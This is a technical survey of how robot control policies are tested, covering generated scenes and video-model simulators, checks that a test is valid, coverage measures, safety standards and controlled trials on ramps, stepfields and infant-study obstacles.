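The program sets its threshold so that the share of ordinary images it flags matches the policy's failure rate in ordinary conditions. The two policies in the study succeeded about 65% of the time in those conditions, so the program flags about 35% of ordinary images. If it then flags 80 of 100 blue-lit images, it predicts a 20% success rate.

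Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions in more than 500 real trials covering twelve changes to the light, the table and nearby objects. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The method also ranked the changes roughly in the right order, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. It correctly predicted that changing the table's height would do far more harm than a person standing nearby. In the real trials, changing the height by a few centimetres cut the success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while the person hardly affected it.

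Some of the error probably comes from the real trials. With about 20 trials per condition, a measured success rate near 50% has a margin of error of 22 points. Unrealistic edits are probably not the main problem, because predictions from real photographs of the changed scenes were no better, with average errors of 20 and 21 points, but that check used only about a fifth as many images.

This method uses only the first image of an episode, so it can't show what the robot would do next. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) simulates the whole episode with Veo, Google's video model. The team trained Veo further on robot recordings to predict the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's planned movements. The policy responds to the predicted images, and the loop continues for eight seconds. To create an unusual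 scene, the team edits the first image and uses another version of Veo to generate the views from the other cameras.

For the team's best policy, Veo predicted that extra toys on the table would do the least harm, a coloured cloth more, and an unfamiliar target object the most. Real trials of the same changes largely confirmed this, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates. However, with only four kinds of change, unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least that high about 7% of the time. The predicted success rates were also all too low. The results support using the simulator to decide which change to investigate, but not using its success rates uncorrected.

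The videos can also show how a policy fails. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a more familiar banana instead. In a separate safety test, the simulated robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and its gripper touched a person's hand near the block. The team recreated this scene with props, and the real robot did the same.

Neither method can test a change that the cameras don't show, such as Majumdar and colleagues' example of an object that becomes heavier but looks the same. A tester also can't set a friction coefficient in a video model, so testing on slippery floors still requires a physics engine.

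| Work | What it generates | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | scenes that explain a behaviour | testing and training |
| Pfaff and colleagues | furnished rooms | testing and training |
| Wan and colleagues | terrain from text or photographs | training |
| Parameswaran and colleagues | terrain based on recent falls | training |
| Wu and colleagues | people's movements around a robot | testing |
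| Ranawaka and colleagues | copies of real tabletops, and variations | copies for both, variations mainly for training |
| Majumdar and colleagues | edited camera images | testing, and choosing what training data to collect |
| Choromanski and colleagues | video of whole episodes | testing |

### Five conditions for a valid test

A failed episode is evidence against a policy only if the test meets five conditions:

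1. **Stable:** objects don't overlap, fall or slide before the robot touches them.
2. **Solvable:** some competent robot could complete the task.
3. **Plausible:** the scenario could occur in the robot's declared operating conditions.
4. **Repeatable:** running it again gives the same result, or the tester knows how much the results vary.
5. **Correctly scored:** the failure criterion gives the right answer.

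Stability is the easiest check to automate. In SceneSmith, an optimizer moves overlapping objects to the nearest positions where they no longer touch, and a physics engine then simulates the objects settling under gravity. After this, 95.6% of the objects in single rooms stayed where they were, compared with 8–61% for earlier systems. In whole houses, only 79.8% did. At those rates, about three objects would move in an average room, and about 43 in an average house with 214 objects.

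A test can also become invalid as the simulated objects settle into place. If a cup slides off a shelf, an instruction to take the cup from the shelf no longer matches the scene, even before the robot moves. The tester should check the instruction against the scene after the objects have stopped moving.

### Showing that a robot could complete the task

Physics can rule out some scenarios. For example, no walking robot that relies on friction can climb a 15-degree ramp if the friction coefficient is below 0.27. A single completed run proves that a scenario is possible, at least in that simulator. Most of the difficult scenarios have neither been ruled out by physics nor completed in a run. For these, a tester can use a reference controller, a trusted policy that tries the task first.

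Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptive Behavior Foundation Model*, trained a humanoid to reproduce human movements on stairs, boxes and slopes. A program adapted each recorded movement to the terrain, and a first policy tried to follow the result. The team discarded the 7.4% of movements this policy couldn't follow. They were selecting training data, but a tester could screen scenarios the same way.

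Whether a test is judged valid depends heavily on the reference policy used to check it. On one of Parameswaran and colleagues' routes over exposed beams, a policy trained on a standard set of hand-designed obstacles failed all 512 trials, while another policy completed the route in 25% of trials. A tester who used only the first policy as the reference would have rejected a route that is possible to complete.

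A reference controller may also have information that the tested policy lacks. If it receives the exact friction of every part of the floor, its success on a patch of ice shows that the robot's legs can make the crossing, but not that a policy without this information could have detected the need to slow down. If the tested policy fails on the ice, that might be a reason to add a sensor rather than retrain the policy.

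### Keeping scenarios realistic and results repeatable

Limits taken from real places can keep scenarios plausible. Parameswaran and colleagues scanned real sites and measured relief, the variation in height within an area 40 cm across, about the size of the robot. A program then planned routes within a chosen range of relief and rejected any that fell outside it. Average relief was 13–14 cm on the easy routes and about 32 cm on the hardest, which had single steps as high as 87 cm. The obstacles are real, but the ranges measure only how difficult a route is, not how often a robot would need to take it. Shi and colleagues' limits on pushes and sensor errors, drawn from field experience, serve a similar purpose.

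A language model can judge plausibility with fewer resources, as in ReGen. However, it may judge a scenario by how often people write about similar ones rather than by whether it could happen. For example, it might reject a scenario in which a robot falls because a carpet has too much grip, although such a carpet tripped Fauna Robotics' robot.

Repeatability requires more than saving the random seed, because replaying a fall with the same seed doesn't show whether it would happen with others. Wu and colleagues therefore reran their most and least effective scenarios 30 times each. In the collision tests, the number of times the robot hit a person had a standard deviation of 5.6 in the most effective scenarios and 2.7 in the least effective, so one run of such a scenario is a poor predictor of the next.

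The video model Veo starts each video from random noise, so the same scene and movements can lead to different outcomes unless the tester also saves and reuses that noise.

### Checking the score

A written rule such as "the cup is within 3 cm of the target" works for one task, but a generator may produce hundreds. Pfaff and colleagues instead use an AI evaluator, which looks up the positions of objects in the simulator, examines rendered images of them, and judges whether the robot has done what the instruction asked. People checked 300 of its judgments and disagreed with one, about a piece of fruit that had landed on the edge of a plate.

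This is a good result, but most of the judgments were probably easy. They covered 100 scenes, each judged before the robot moved, after a standard policy had run, and after a deliberately worsened version had run. The two policies succeeded in 16% and 12% of the scenes, so there were only about 28 successes. If no task was complete at the start, an evaluator that always answered "not done" would have agreed with people about 91% of the time. Even if the real evaluator recognized all 28 successes, its long-run miss rate could still be as high as 10%, according to the exact binomial bound. Pfaff and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluator is not deterministic, so it may judge the same run differently if asked again.

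They conclude from the standard policy's 16% success rate and the worsened policy's 12% that their system can detect meaningful differences between policies, but the gap is too small to show this by itself. If the two sets of runs were independent, the 4-point difference would have a margin of error of almost 10 points. Running both policies in the same scenes can make a comparison more sensitive, but not enough here. Even if the standard policy solved the same 12 scenes as the worsened one plus four others, two equally good policies would produce such a four-to-none split in its favor one time in 16. Reliably detecting a true difference between 16% and 12% would take about 1,200 independent scenes for each policy.

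Numerical scores can also be flawed. Wu and colleagues measure unsteady motion by averaging how quickly the robot's acceleration changes. In the formula as printed, increases and decreases cancel out, so a robot that starts and ends at rest would score zero however violently it shook in between. Their reported scores are well above zero, so the software presumably ignores the sign of each change. They also count time spent standing still as a sign of poor performance, but replays showed that the robot was sometimes right to wait. A tester can catch both kinds of mistake by scoring a few runs where the right answer is obvious.

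### Failures that the simulator causes

In one of the videos Choromanski and colleagues generated with the video model Veo, an object appears out of nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. If the robot then knocks that object over, the video model has caused the failure. The team says that contact with small objects is still hard to simulate with Veo, so these errors are most likely during such contact, which is also where a robot arm's edge cases often occur.

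Edited images can mislead a policy in a less obvious way. Majumdar and colleagues report that their edits change the colour of the light but not the shadows. They also edit each camera's image separately, so an added object may have one shape in the overhead image and another in the wrist camera's image. A policy that performs badly on these mismatched images may have no trouble with a real object.

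Physics engines can contain mistakes that are harder to see. For a leg moving through water, Wan and colleagues use the standard drag formula

drag = ½ × drag coefficient × water density × area × speed².

The area in the drag formula should be the leg's outline seen from the front, which for a cylinder of radius r in water of depth h is 2 × r × h. The paper gives 2π × r × h, the area of the whole curved surface. For a leg with a radius of 5 cm moving at 1 m/s through 30 cm of seawater, with a drag coefficient of 1, the correct drag is about 15 N, but the printed formula gives 48 N. If the software uses the printed formula, a policy that fails in deep water may have been tested against about three times the real drag. Comparing the simulated force with one measurement from a water tank would reveal the error.

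Testing in a second simulator can expose simulator faults that nobody thought to look for. Wang and colleagues trained and tested their humanoid in NVIDIA's Isaac Lab, where it completed 94.0% of 1,650 trials on uneven terrain. When they repeated the evaluation in MuJoCo, the completion rate fell by 4.9 points. This suggests that most of the successes didn't depend on one simulator's physics, but an overall rate can hide differences that cancel out. A tester has to rerun the same scenario in both simulators to check a particular fall. If the robot falls in only one, a simulator fault may be the cause. A fall in both is stronger evidence against the policy, unless the simulators share the same mistake.

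### Filters that are too lax or too strict

Even a small share of impossible scenes can cause more failures than the robot's real faults do. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 scenes, of which 50 are impossible, and the robot fails in 2% of the other 950. It also fails in all 50 impossible scenes, so only 19 of its 69 failures reveal a real fault. A filter that checks only for overlapping objects might remove 30 of the impossible scenes. A stricter filter that requires a reference controller to succeed on its first try might remove all 50, but also 12 of the 19 scenes that reveal real faults.

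| Filter | Failures in impossible scenes | Real failures found | Share of failures that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 19 | 28% |
| Lax | 20 | 19 | 49% |
| Strict | 0 | 7 | 100% |

The lax filter becomes a bigger problem as policies improve. If the robot failed in only 0.2% of the possible scenes, about two of the 22 failures left after the lax filter would be real.

Strict filters remove difficult cases more often than easy ones. Wang and colleagues' reference policy rejected about 5% of walks and runs but about 20% of flips. Some of those flips may have been impossible on the terrain, while others may only have been too hard for that policy, and the filter can't distinguish between them.

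Limits set from field data have the same weakness. Suppose an operator measures mu on 1,000 crossings of the invented factory ramp and excludes every value below the lowest one found. If conditions stay the same, the next crossing has about a one in 1,000 chance of being more slippery than any measured. A fleet of 500 robots would again have such a crossing about every other night.

A tester can label scenarios as possible, impossible or undecided instead of deleting the doubtful ones. A scenario is possible if a run has completed it and impossible if it violates a law of physics. People can inspect a sample of the undecided scenarios, starting with those in which the tested policy failed, and the tester can rerun the rest whenever a stronger reference policy becomes available. The route over the beams would have stayed undecided after 512 failures and been relabeled as possible after a single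 success by the other policy.

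## How coverage of edge cases is judged

After removing the invalid scenarios, a tester still has to decide whether the remaining ones are enough. Coverage is the share of a list of relevant scenarios that the tests have exercised. The same 16 tests of the ramp robot can cover 100% of one list and less than 2% of another, so a coverage figure means little unless the list is given.

| Measure | What the tester counts |
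|---|---|
| Range | share of each parameter's range that has at least one test |
| Largest gap | widest stretch of a range with no test |
| Combinations | share of all pairs or triples of values that occur together in some test |
| Situations | share of listed situations that the robot has met |
| Behaviours | kinds of movement or failure seen so far |
| Neural activity | share of the policy's neurons that the tests have activated |

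### Ranges and gaps

Suppose a tester divides the ramp robot's friction range, from 0.2 to 1.0, into ten equal bins and runs 1,000 tests, all with friction above 0.28. Nine bins contain tests, so range coverage is 90%, but the empty bin covers the most slippery floors. A bin with one test also counts as much as a bin with 500.

The tester finds the largest gap by sorting the tested values, together with the ends of the range, and taking the widest distance between neighbours. In this example it is about 0.08. A second plan with tests at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and so on has a gap of 0.1, so it looks slightly worse, although it includes the slippery end. A gap's position can matter more than its width. Tests can also miss failures in narrow gaps, as with the Cassie policy that turned aside only on a platform of one particular width.

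Both measures assess one parameter at a time. A tester could get a full score by trying every friction value in bright light and every light level on a dry floor, without ever testing the robot on a wet ramp in dim light.

### Combinations of conditions

Now give the ramp robot five conditions with four levels each, from 0 (easiest) to 3 (hardest).

| Level | Slope | Light | Friction (mu) | Bump | Load |
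|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 500 lux | 1.0 | 0 mm | 0 kg |
| 1 | 2% | 100 lux | 0.7 | 10 mm | 1 kg |
| 2 | 5% | 20 lux | 0.4 | 20 mm | 2 kg |
| 3 | 7% | 5 lux | 0.2 | 30 mm | 3 kg |

Five conditions with four levels each give 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 scenarios. The conditions form 10 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, for 160 combinations in total. Each test covers 10 of these, one from each pair of conditions, so covering all 160 takes at least 16 tests. The plan below covers them in 16. Each cell is one test, and its three digits are the levels of friction, bump and load.

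| | 500 lux | 100 lux | 20 lux | 5 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0% slope** | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 3, 1, 2 |
| **2% slope** | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 0 | 2, 0, 3 |
| **5% slope** | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 3 | 1, 3, 0 |
| **7% slope** | 3, 3, 3 | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 2 | 0, 2, 1 |

Mathematicians call such a plan an orthogonal array. Sloane's *A library of over 200 orthogonal arrays* collects arrays in which any set of columns, up to a stated number, contains every possible combination of values equally often. In this plan that number is two, and every pair of values occurs once in any two columns.

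Suppose the robot falls only when the floor is wettest, the slope steepest and the light dimmest. The plan tests the steepest slope in the dimmest light on a dry floor, the wettest floor on the steepest slope in bright light, and the wettest floor in the dimmest light on flat ground. Pair coverage is 100%, but the robot passes all 16 tests because none of them combines all three conditions.

This plan would even miss a failure that occurs whenever all three conditions are at one of their two hardest levels, which is an eighth of all scenarios. Sixteen scenarios picked at random would have only a 12% chance of missing it. The plan misses it because its pattern is too regular. The tester can easily fix this by shuffling the levels of each condition before filling in the plan, which lowers the chance of missing the failure to about 6%.

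The 16 tests cover 160 of the 640 possible combinations of three values, or 25%. A plan of 64 tests can cover all 640, and a plan of 256 tests can cover every combination of four values.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many conditions must combine to cause a typical failure. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that a single condition or a combination of two causes most software failures, and that combinations of three or more cause progressively fewer. For very strong assurance, it recommends testing all combinations of four to six values. For the ramp robot, that means running at least a quarter of all the scenarios, so the reduction in tests is modest. With 20 conditions of four levels each, the reduction is enormous because there are about a trillion scenarios.

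The pattern may not hold for robots. A program can fail because two inputs have particular values, whereas a robot may fall because several small difficulties add up. Changed light and a moved camera added up in a similar way in LIBERO-Plus.

A tester can also apply the measure to tests designed for another purpose, as Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues do in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*. Sixteen random ramp scenarios would contain about 103 of the 160 pairs on average, and the tester could then add scenarios to cover the missing 57.

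### Situations the robot has met

Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, proposed counting the external situations in which a robot has been tested. In their example of a self-driving car, they list 15 junction shapes (one for each combination of roads leaving in up to four directions) and four kinds of road user (car, bicycle, lorry and pedestrian). Testing the car with each item at least once means covering 19 items, while testing it with every kind of road user at every junction shape means covering 60 combinations.

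Each box depends on what they call a uniformity hypothesis, the assumption that the robot will behave the same way, or at least fail the same way, throughout the box. This is often false. For example, their car might turn beside a lorry without allowing for the way the lorry's rear wheels swing out. Tests might reveal this fault only when the two vehicles are travelling in certain directions. The boxes don't record those directions, so the tests could tick all 60 boxes without revealing the fault.

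ANYbotics found that "has passed through a doorway" was too broad a category for judging coverage. Khatiri and colleagues added a way to move the robot's starting point, because the robot may detect the same obstacles from different viewpoints.

Coverage also depends on when the tester ticks the box. On the ramp, a tester using the simple method ticks "bump on a wet floor" as soon as the scene contains both. Under a stricter method, the tester waits until a foot lands on the bump during the run. If the robot happens to step over the bump every time, the combination still counts as covered under the simple method, but not under the strict one. Alexander and colleagues consider the strict method more powerful, but it is harder to satisfy because the tester has to predict what the robot will do.

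Most later work on situation coverage concerns cars. One exception is *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025), which applies it to a drone that surveys a mine. Five conditions with two values each gave 32 situations. In total darkness, the simulated drone, which had a depth camera, flew a short way and turned a corner before it hit a bar. The only other light setting was normal artificial light, so even full coverage would not include a dim tunnel.

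Lesage and Alexander tested a cobot, an industrial robot that works close to people. In *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, Proma and Alexander (2023) point out that the search in that study was guided by the safety problems it found rather than by coverage. This makes it harder to argue that the testing was thorough.

### A shared list for robot arms

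Teams can't compare their coverage if each writes its own list of edge cases. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common list of 22 kinds of change, called axes. It groups them by whether they affect what the robot sees, what the instruction says, what movement the task requires, or some combination of these. For example, lighting affects what the robot sees, while surface friction changes the required movement but is invisible to the camera.

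Their own benchmark on a real arm covers 13 of the 22 axes and leaves out both lighting and surface friction. They say some axes did not suit the chosen tasks. A second set of trials, on two-armed robots, varies the lighting. Of the 15 earlier benchmarks, datasets and policies they reviewed, only two varied hidden properties of an object, such as its mass or friction.

The grouping has some experimental support. Gao and colleagues compared how well different policies did on each axis and found an average correlation of 0.84 between purely visual axes, but only 0.02 between axes in different groups. A policy's performance under one visual change may therefore help predict its performance under another, but not under a change that requires new movements. However, the comparison involved few policies, and the correlation within the group of wording changes was also close to zero (−0.07).

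Gao and colleagues argue that their broad groups are complete, but say that they derived the 22 axes from experience and that others may need to add more.

The benchmark has 59 conditions, with five trials of each condition for each of three policies. Five successes in five trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. As *X2Real* (2026) also describes, a general policy needs tests across many skills and conditions, but each test must be repeated to give reliable results. Simulation makes it easier to do both because each run takes fewer resources.

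### Behaviours and neural activity

A tester can count the different things the robot does instead of listing conditions. Khatiri and colleagues sort each run into success, a stop by the safety function, or running out of time. These three categories are easy to cover but give little information about causes. The Cassie terrain archive used much finer divisions, but some of its empty cells may be impossible to fill, so nobody knows what full coverage would be.

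*VLAMotor* (2026), a test generator for vision-language-action models, reports coverage of the robot's trajectories separately from the failures it finds. It improved trajectory coverage by 18.93% and failure detection by 6.76% over an earlier tool, VLATest. In its main experiment, 1,108 of 1,200 tests made the policy fail. The generator is therefore good at finding difficult tests, but the 1,108 failures could all have the same cause.

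Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose activity, scaled from 0 to 1, exceeds a chosen threshold during the tests. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where developers check that their tests have run every line of code. Coverage depends heavily on the threshold. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, give an example with six neurons in which coverage is 67% with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75.

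Researchers have since proposed many variants. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) combines several in one program. These include measures of how unusual an input is compared with the training data and how well the tests explore the boundary between two decisions. The paper cites interviews in which industrial developers said the existing tools were hard to use.

The program takes a fixed set of inputs, which suits an image classifier. A robot's later camera images depend on its earlier movements, so a tester would first have to record the images from complete episodes. Even then, the score would not measure whether the robot fell.

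### Does higher coverage find more faults?

The evidence for situation coverage is disappointing so far. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) planted seven faults in a simple driving program and divided the possible road maps into 216 cells. They gave two test generators the same computing time, with one running a map only if it filled an empty cell and the other running every random map it made.

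| | Guided by coverage | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Cells covered | about 80% | 36% |
| Planted faults found | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Maps that revealed all seven faults | about 27% | about 20% |
| Average faults revealed per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |

Testing with more than twice the coverage found no additional faults. But the team had chosen faults so easy to trigger that random testing found them all, so the test could not show much of a difference. The program also had accidents in about a third of runs with no planted fault, and the scoring could count these as detections. Coverage had its biggest advantage, 16 percentage points, on two faults that mattered only while the car was overtaking.

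Proma and Alexander repeated the comparison with subtler faults, expecting coverage-guided testing to do better. They used a more realistic simulator and a generator from Tahir and Alexander's *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021). Random testing still revealed the faults better. But they compared total failures, and a method that spreads its tests evenly may produce fewer failures while finding more kinds of failure. With one fault planted, the coverage-guided tests produced fewer failures than with none, so the counts are a poor measure of how well a method detects faults.

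The results are worse for neuron coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 sets of test images while pushing neuron coverage up in eight networks, six that classified images and two that steered cars. They then compared coverage with the share of images that fooled the network. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation, while 33 were negative. Raising coverage also tended to make the images less natural, with a negative correlation in 44 of 64 results.

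They conclude that neuron coverage is a risky target for generating tests, but do not call it useless. Their study also covered only mistakes caused by small, deliberate changes to an image, which are a different kind of fault from a robot's errors on a wet floor.

Newer measures have other problems. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines one called NLC, which is based on how much the activity of neurons varies. Suppose a neuron's activity is +10 in one test and −10 in another, a variance of 100. Adding two tests with activities of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so more testing gives less coverage. NLC's inventors dealt with this by ignoring tests that lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same images changed the score by up to 10.42%.

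Kim and colleagues argue that a coverage measure should never fall when tests are added, should not depend on their order, and should have a known maximum. They also warn against equating coverage with fault detection, because a test set of only edge cases may find many faults while covering little. They report a more promising measure, input distribution coverage, which uses a second network to learn the main features of the inputs and then counts combinations of those features. This measure correlates strongly with fault detection.

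*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that high neuron coverage may only mean that the tests share the biases of the training data. If a walking policy was never trained on thick carpet, it may have no neurons that respond specifically to carpet, so tests without carpet could activate every neuron.

Planting faults gives a more direct check of a test set. The tester makes altered copies of the policy, for example with a delayed foot sensor, and counts how many of them the tests expose:

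mutation score = altered copies detected / all altered copies.

The tests for the mine drone exposed all three planted faults, one of which delayed the detection of a person by three seconds. Three faults is a small sample, and the study did not compare these tests with random ones.

### What the standards ask for

The best-known standards on scenario testing come from driving. ISO 21448 covers harm caused by road vehicles in which nothing has broken, for instance when a camera misreads a scene. It classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers who follow it must reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios to an acceptable level. Under this classification, the high-grip carpet was an unknown hazard until it tripped Fauna Robotics' robot, and the wet, dim ramp is a known one.

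ISO 34502 describes how to derive test scenarios for automated driving on motorways from what can go wrong in perception, traffic and vehicle control. UL 4600 covers autonomous products more broadly and requires a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. According to the University of York, the evidence for a self-driving vehicle has to combine formal analysis, two kinds of software testing, and trials on both a closed course and public roads. Neither standard sets a coverage percentage that every product has to reach.

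As of 2026, standards for walking robots and robot arms do not appear to have a direct equivalent. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, concentrates on hazards and protective measures. ASTM's practice for documenting environmental conditions helps testers describe a ramp consistently, but it does not specify how many ramps to test. Robot developers can still borrow the idea of a safety case and include situation coverage in its evidence.

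### Coverage or probability

Critics can object that coverage gives every scenario the same weight. Suppose 95% of the ramp robot's crossings fall into 20 of the 1,024 scenarios. Testing only the other 1,004 would give 98% coverage but represent just 5% of the crossings. An estimated failure rate accounts for how often each scenario occurs, so it is the better guide to whether the robot is ready for use.

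Alexander and colleagues reply that the frequencies are uncertain, and that some situations will be more common than the tester thinks. They suggest a wide margin, so that a tester who needs to consider every situation with a probability above one in a million might have to include those estimated at one in 100 million. They also doubt that developers can run enough detailed simulations to support strong statistical claims.

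The two methods work best together. A coverage table shows which regions an importance-sampling plan has missed, and a missed region with a high estimated frequency is an obvious place to test next.

Neither method reveals a condition that nobody listed. Alexander and colleagues describe a vehicle whose software distinguishes dry, wet and icy weather. Testing all three covers every category in the software, but not snow. They recommend building the list from the robot's surroundings instead of its specification, so that testers are less likely to repeat the developers' mistakes. Testers can then use real failures to correct the list. If a robot fails at a customer's site in a way that fits no existing box, the tester adds one, and the coverage figure should fall.

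### When to stop testing

No rule can tell a tester that every important failure has been found, but several give a reason to stop.

| Stop when | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| the tests include every pair or triple of levels | one easy run per combination satisfies the rule |
| new runs reveal no new kinds of failure | the search may be stuck, or the categories too broad |
| the upper bound on the failure rate is below the limit | the frequencies in use may be wrong |
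| the tests have exposed every planted fault | real faults may be harder to find |
| the time or money runs out | this has nothing to do with the robot |

Kuhn, Kacker and Lei propose using combination coverage to set the number of tests in *Measuring and Specifying Combinatorial Coverage of Test Input Configurations*. For the ramp robot, covering all triples would take 64 tests. But if the robot falls in 10% of runs of one of those scenarios, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem. Twenty runs with different random seeds have an 88% chance of including at least one fall. Repeating all 64 tests 20 times makes 1,280 runs, which take about 34 minutes at 1.6 seconds each. Alexander and colleagues similarly suggest perhaps ten different runs for each box.

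The Good–Turing estimate puts the chance that the next run will reveal a new kind of failure at roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. If 1,000 random runs produce eight kinds of failure and three of them occur only once, the chance is about 0.3% per run. A fleet of 500 robots making one crossing each would then have, on average, about 1.5 failures of an unseen kind, so it would be too soon to stop testing. The estimate assumes independent runs, with scenarios drawn as often as they occur in use, so it doesn't apply to a search that chooses difficult scenarios on purpose.

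Under any of these rules, coverage applies to one version of the policy. Retraining that stops the robot falling on the wet ramp can make it fall on the dry one, so the tester has to rerun the old tests before counting them towards the new version's coverage.

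## Controlled experiments on real robots

A fall in simulation is stronger evidence against a policy if a real robot also falls under the same conditions. An informal trial may not show whether it does, because the floor can dry between runs and a tester can unintentionally favour the new policy. In a controlled experiment, the tester changes one thing at a time, keeps the other conditions steady and decides beforehand how to score each run.

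### Setting up a fair trial

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a retrained policy gets up the wet, dim ramp more often than the old one. A controlled trial might work like this:

1. Build a ramp with a 7% grade and screw the cable cover down so that it can't shift.
2. Wet the ramp with a measured amount of water, drag a weighted spare foot across it to measure the friction, and check the brightness with a light meter.
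3. Mark where each foot goes at the start.
4. Run the two policies in pairs, tossing a coin to decide which goes first, and repeat the measurements before each pair.
5. Have someone else load the policies under code names, so that the person scoring doesn't know which one is running.
6. Decide on the number of pairs before starting.
7. Hang the robot from a slack safety rope, and count a run as a failure if the rope has to hold the robot up.

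Running the old and new policies in pairs keeps slow changes in test conditions from biasing the comparison. If the old policy did all its runs first and the ramp dried during the day, the new policy would have more grip and look better than it is. Hiding the policy's name from the tester matters most for difficult judgments, such as when to grab the rope. A tester who stops a dangerous run early should still count it, since leaving it out makes the policy look safer than it is.

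Understanding Robots reports about 18 trials per robot per day for Pantograph. At that pace, one robot would need nearly six days to complete fifty pairs, or 100 runs.

### Standard ramps, stepped blocks and loose ground

Testers can use existing designs for their apparatus. NIST has designed a set of physical tests for emergency robots, and ASTM publishes the finished ones as standards. *Ground Tests* (Jacoff, 2022) lists several that involve difficult ground.

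| Terrain | ASTM method | What the robot crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous ramps | E2826 | 15-degree ramps that join up |
| Crossing ramps | E2827 | 15-degree ramps that meet at abrupt edges |
| Stepfields | E2828 | square blocks of different heights |
| Gravel | E2991 | loose stones |
| Sand | E2992 | loose sand |
| Inclined plane | E2803 | a flat slope with an adjustable angle |

*Arena Fabrication Guide for Salvador, Brazil (2025)* (Jacoff and Virts, 2025) gives building instructions for RoboCupRescue, an annual contest for rescue robots. Its crossing-ramp lane is 2.4 m wide and 4.8 m long, with walls 60 cm high. The lane holds 32 wooden ramps, each about 60 cm square and 15 cm tall at the high end. Neighbouring ramps face different ways, so the slope under each foot keeps changing direction.

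The middle of the lane can also tilt by 15 degrees. A ramp facing the same way as the tilt then slopes at 30 degrees, and the friction coefficient needed to stand on it rises from 0.27 to 0.58.

To make each ramp slippery, the builder loosely bolts a thin disk, 50 cm across, to its centre. The disk turns when a foot pushes it sideways, which imitates dust-covered concrete in a collapsed building. Lines drawn on the disk show whether the robot has turned it. A single friction coefficient can't describe this surface, because the disk turns easily but doesn't slide towards or away from its bolt. A simulator would have to model each disk as a separate object on a pivot.

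NIST's *Test Methods* scores a robot on whether it completes ten figure-eight laps and on its average time per lap. The contest allows ten minutes for ten repetitions. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Response Robot Mobility Using Symmetric Stepfields Terrains* (2020) calls for 10 to 30 repetitions in 10 to 30 minutes. A repetition doesn't count if the robot leaves the apparatus, damages it enough to need repair, or gets outside help. ASTM ranks completeness first, reliability second and efficiency third, and says that results from apparatus of different sizes aren't comparable. Ten laps without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, and 30 such laps with a rate of up to 10%.

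ASTM wrote the stepfield method for remotely operated robots, with the operator out of sight and hearing, so a score partly reflects the operator's skill. Autonomous robots can also use the apparatus, and some have in contests for four-legged robots. After the 2023 contest in London, the test lanes went to the UK Atomic Energy Authority, which evaluates legged robots for cleaning up nuclear waste.

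The design also affects how many laboratories can repeat a test. ASTM calls its stepfields cheap and easy to build, but Jacoff, who directs the tests at NIST, calls them the most expensive test his team builds. He wants something easier to rearrange, especially for legged robots. The 2025 version uses blocks 30 cm square, with 15 cm steps. The guide adds a wheeled wooden frame for robots that might fall. Two people roll the frame above the robot, and one holds the safety rope.

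### Cassie on obstacles designed for infants

Crowley, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robots Like Human Infants*, tested Cassie on simulated copies of obstacles that psychologists use to study how infants walk. The team ran all of Cassie's trials in the simulator MuJoCo and none on a real robot. The study is still useful for planning hardware trials because its design comes from physical experiments with infants.

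| Obstacle | Easiest | Hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Downward slope, 1.5 m long | 0° | 90° |
| Drop-off | 0 m | 1.5 m |
| Gap | 0 m | 1 m |
| Bridge, 1.5 m long | 1.02 m wide | 2 cm wide |

The simulated Cassie started 3 to 3.5 m from the obstacle and had 50 trials at each of 101 difficulty levels, or 5,050 trials per obstacle. An infant can do only a few dozen trials before getting tired or fussy. At one trial a minute, the pace of the NIST lanes, a real Cassie would need 84 hours per obstacle, not counting repairs after falls from a 1.5 m ledge.

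Policies trained on a single obstacle did best on that obstacle, although they had less practice on it than the policy trained on all four (20,000 rounds of training against 27,500). On gaps, the policy trained on all four obstacles and the one trained on ordinary rough terrain did no better than a policy that couldn't see the ground. On bridges, none of these policies reached 78%, even at the easiest level.

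Crowley and colleagues also measured what the robot did before it reached the obstacle. Experienced infants slow down and shorten their steps, while beginners walk straight over the edge and an experimenter has to catch them. Cassie hardly slowed down. For example, its speed fell only from 0.83 to 0.76 m/s as the difficulty rose from zero to half the maximum. The team suggests this may be because its training penalized departures from the commanded speed. But with most of the policies, the robot did adjust where it put its last foot before a drop-off, moving it from about 15 cm to about 8 cm from the edge.

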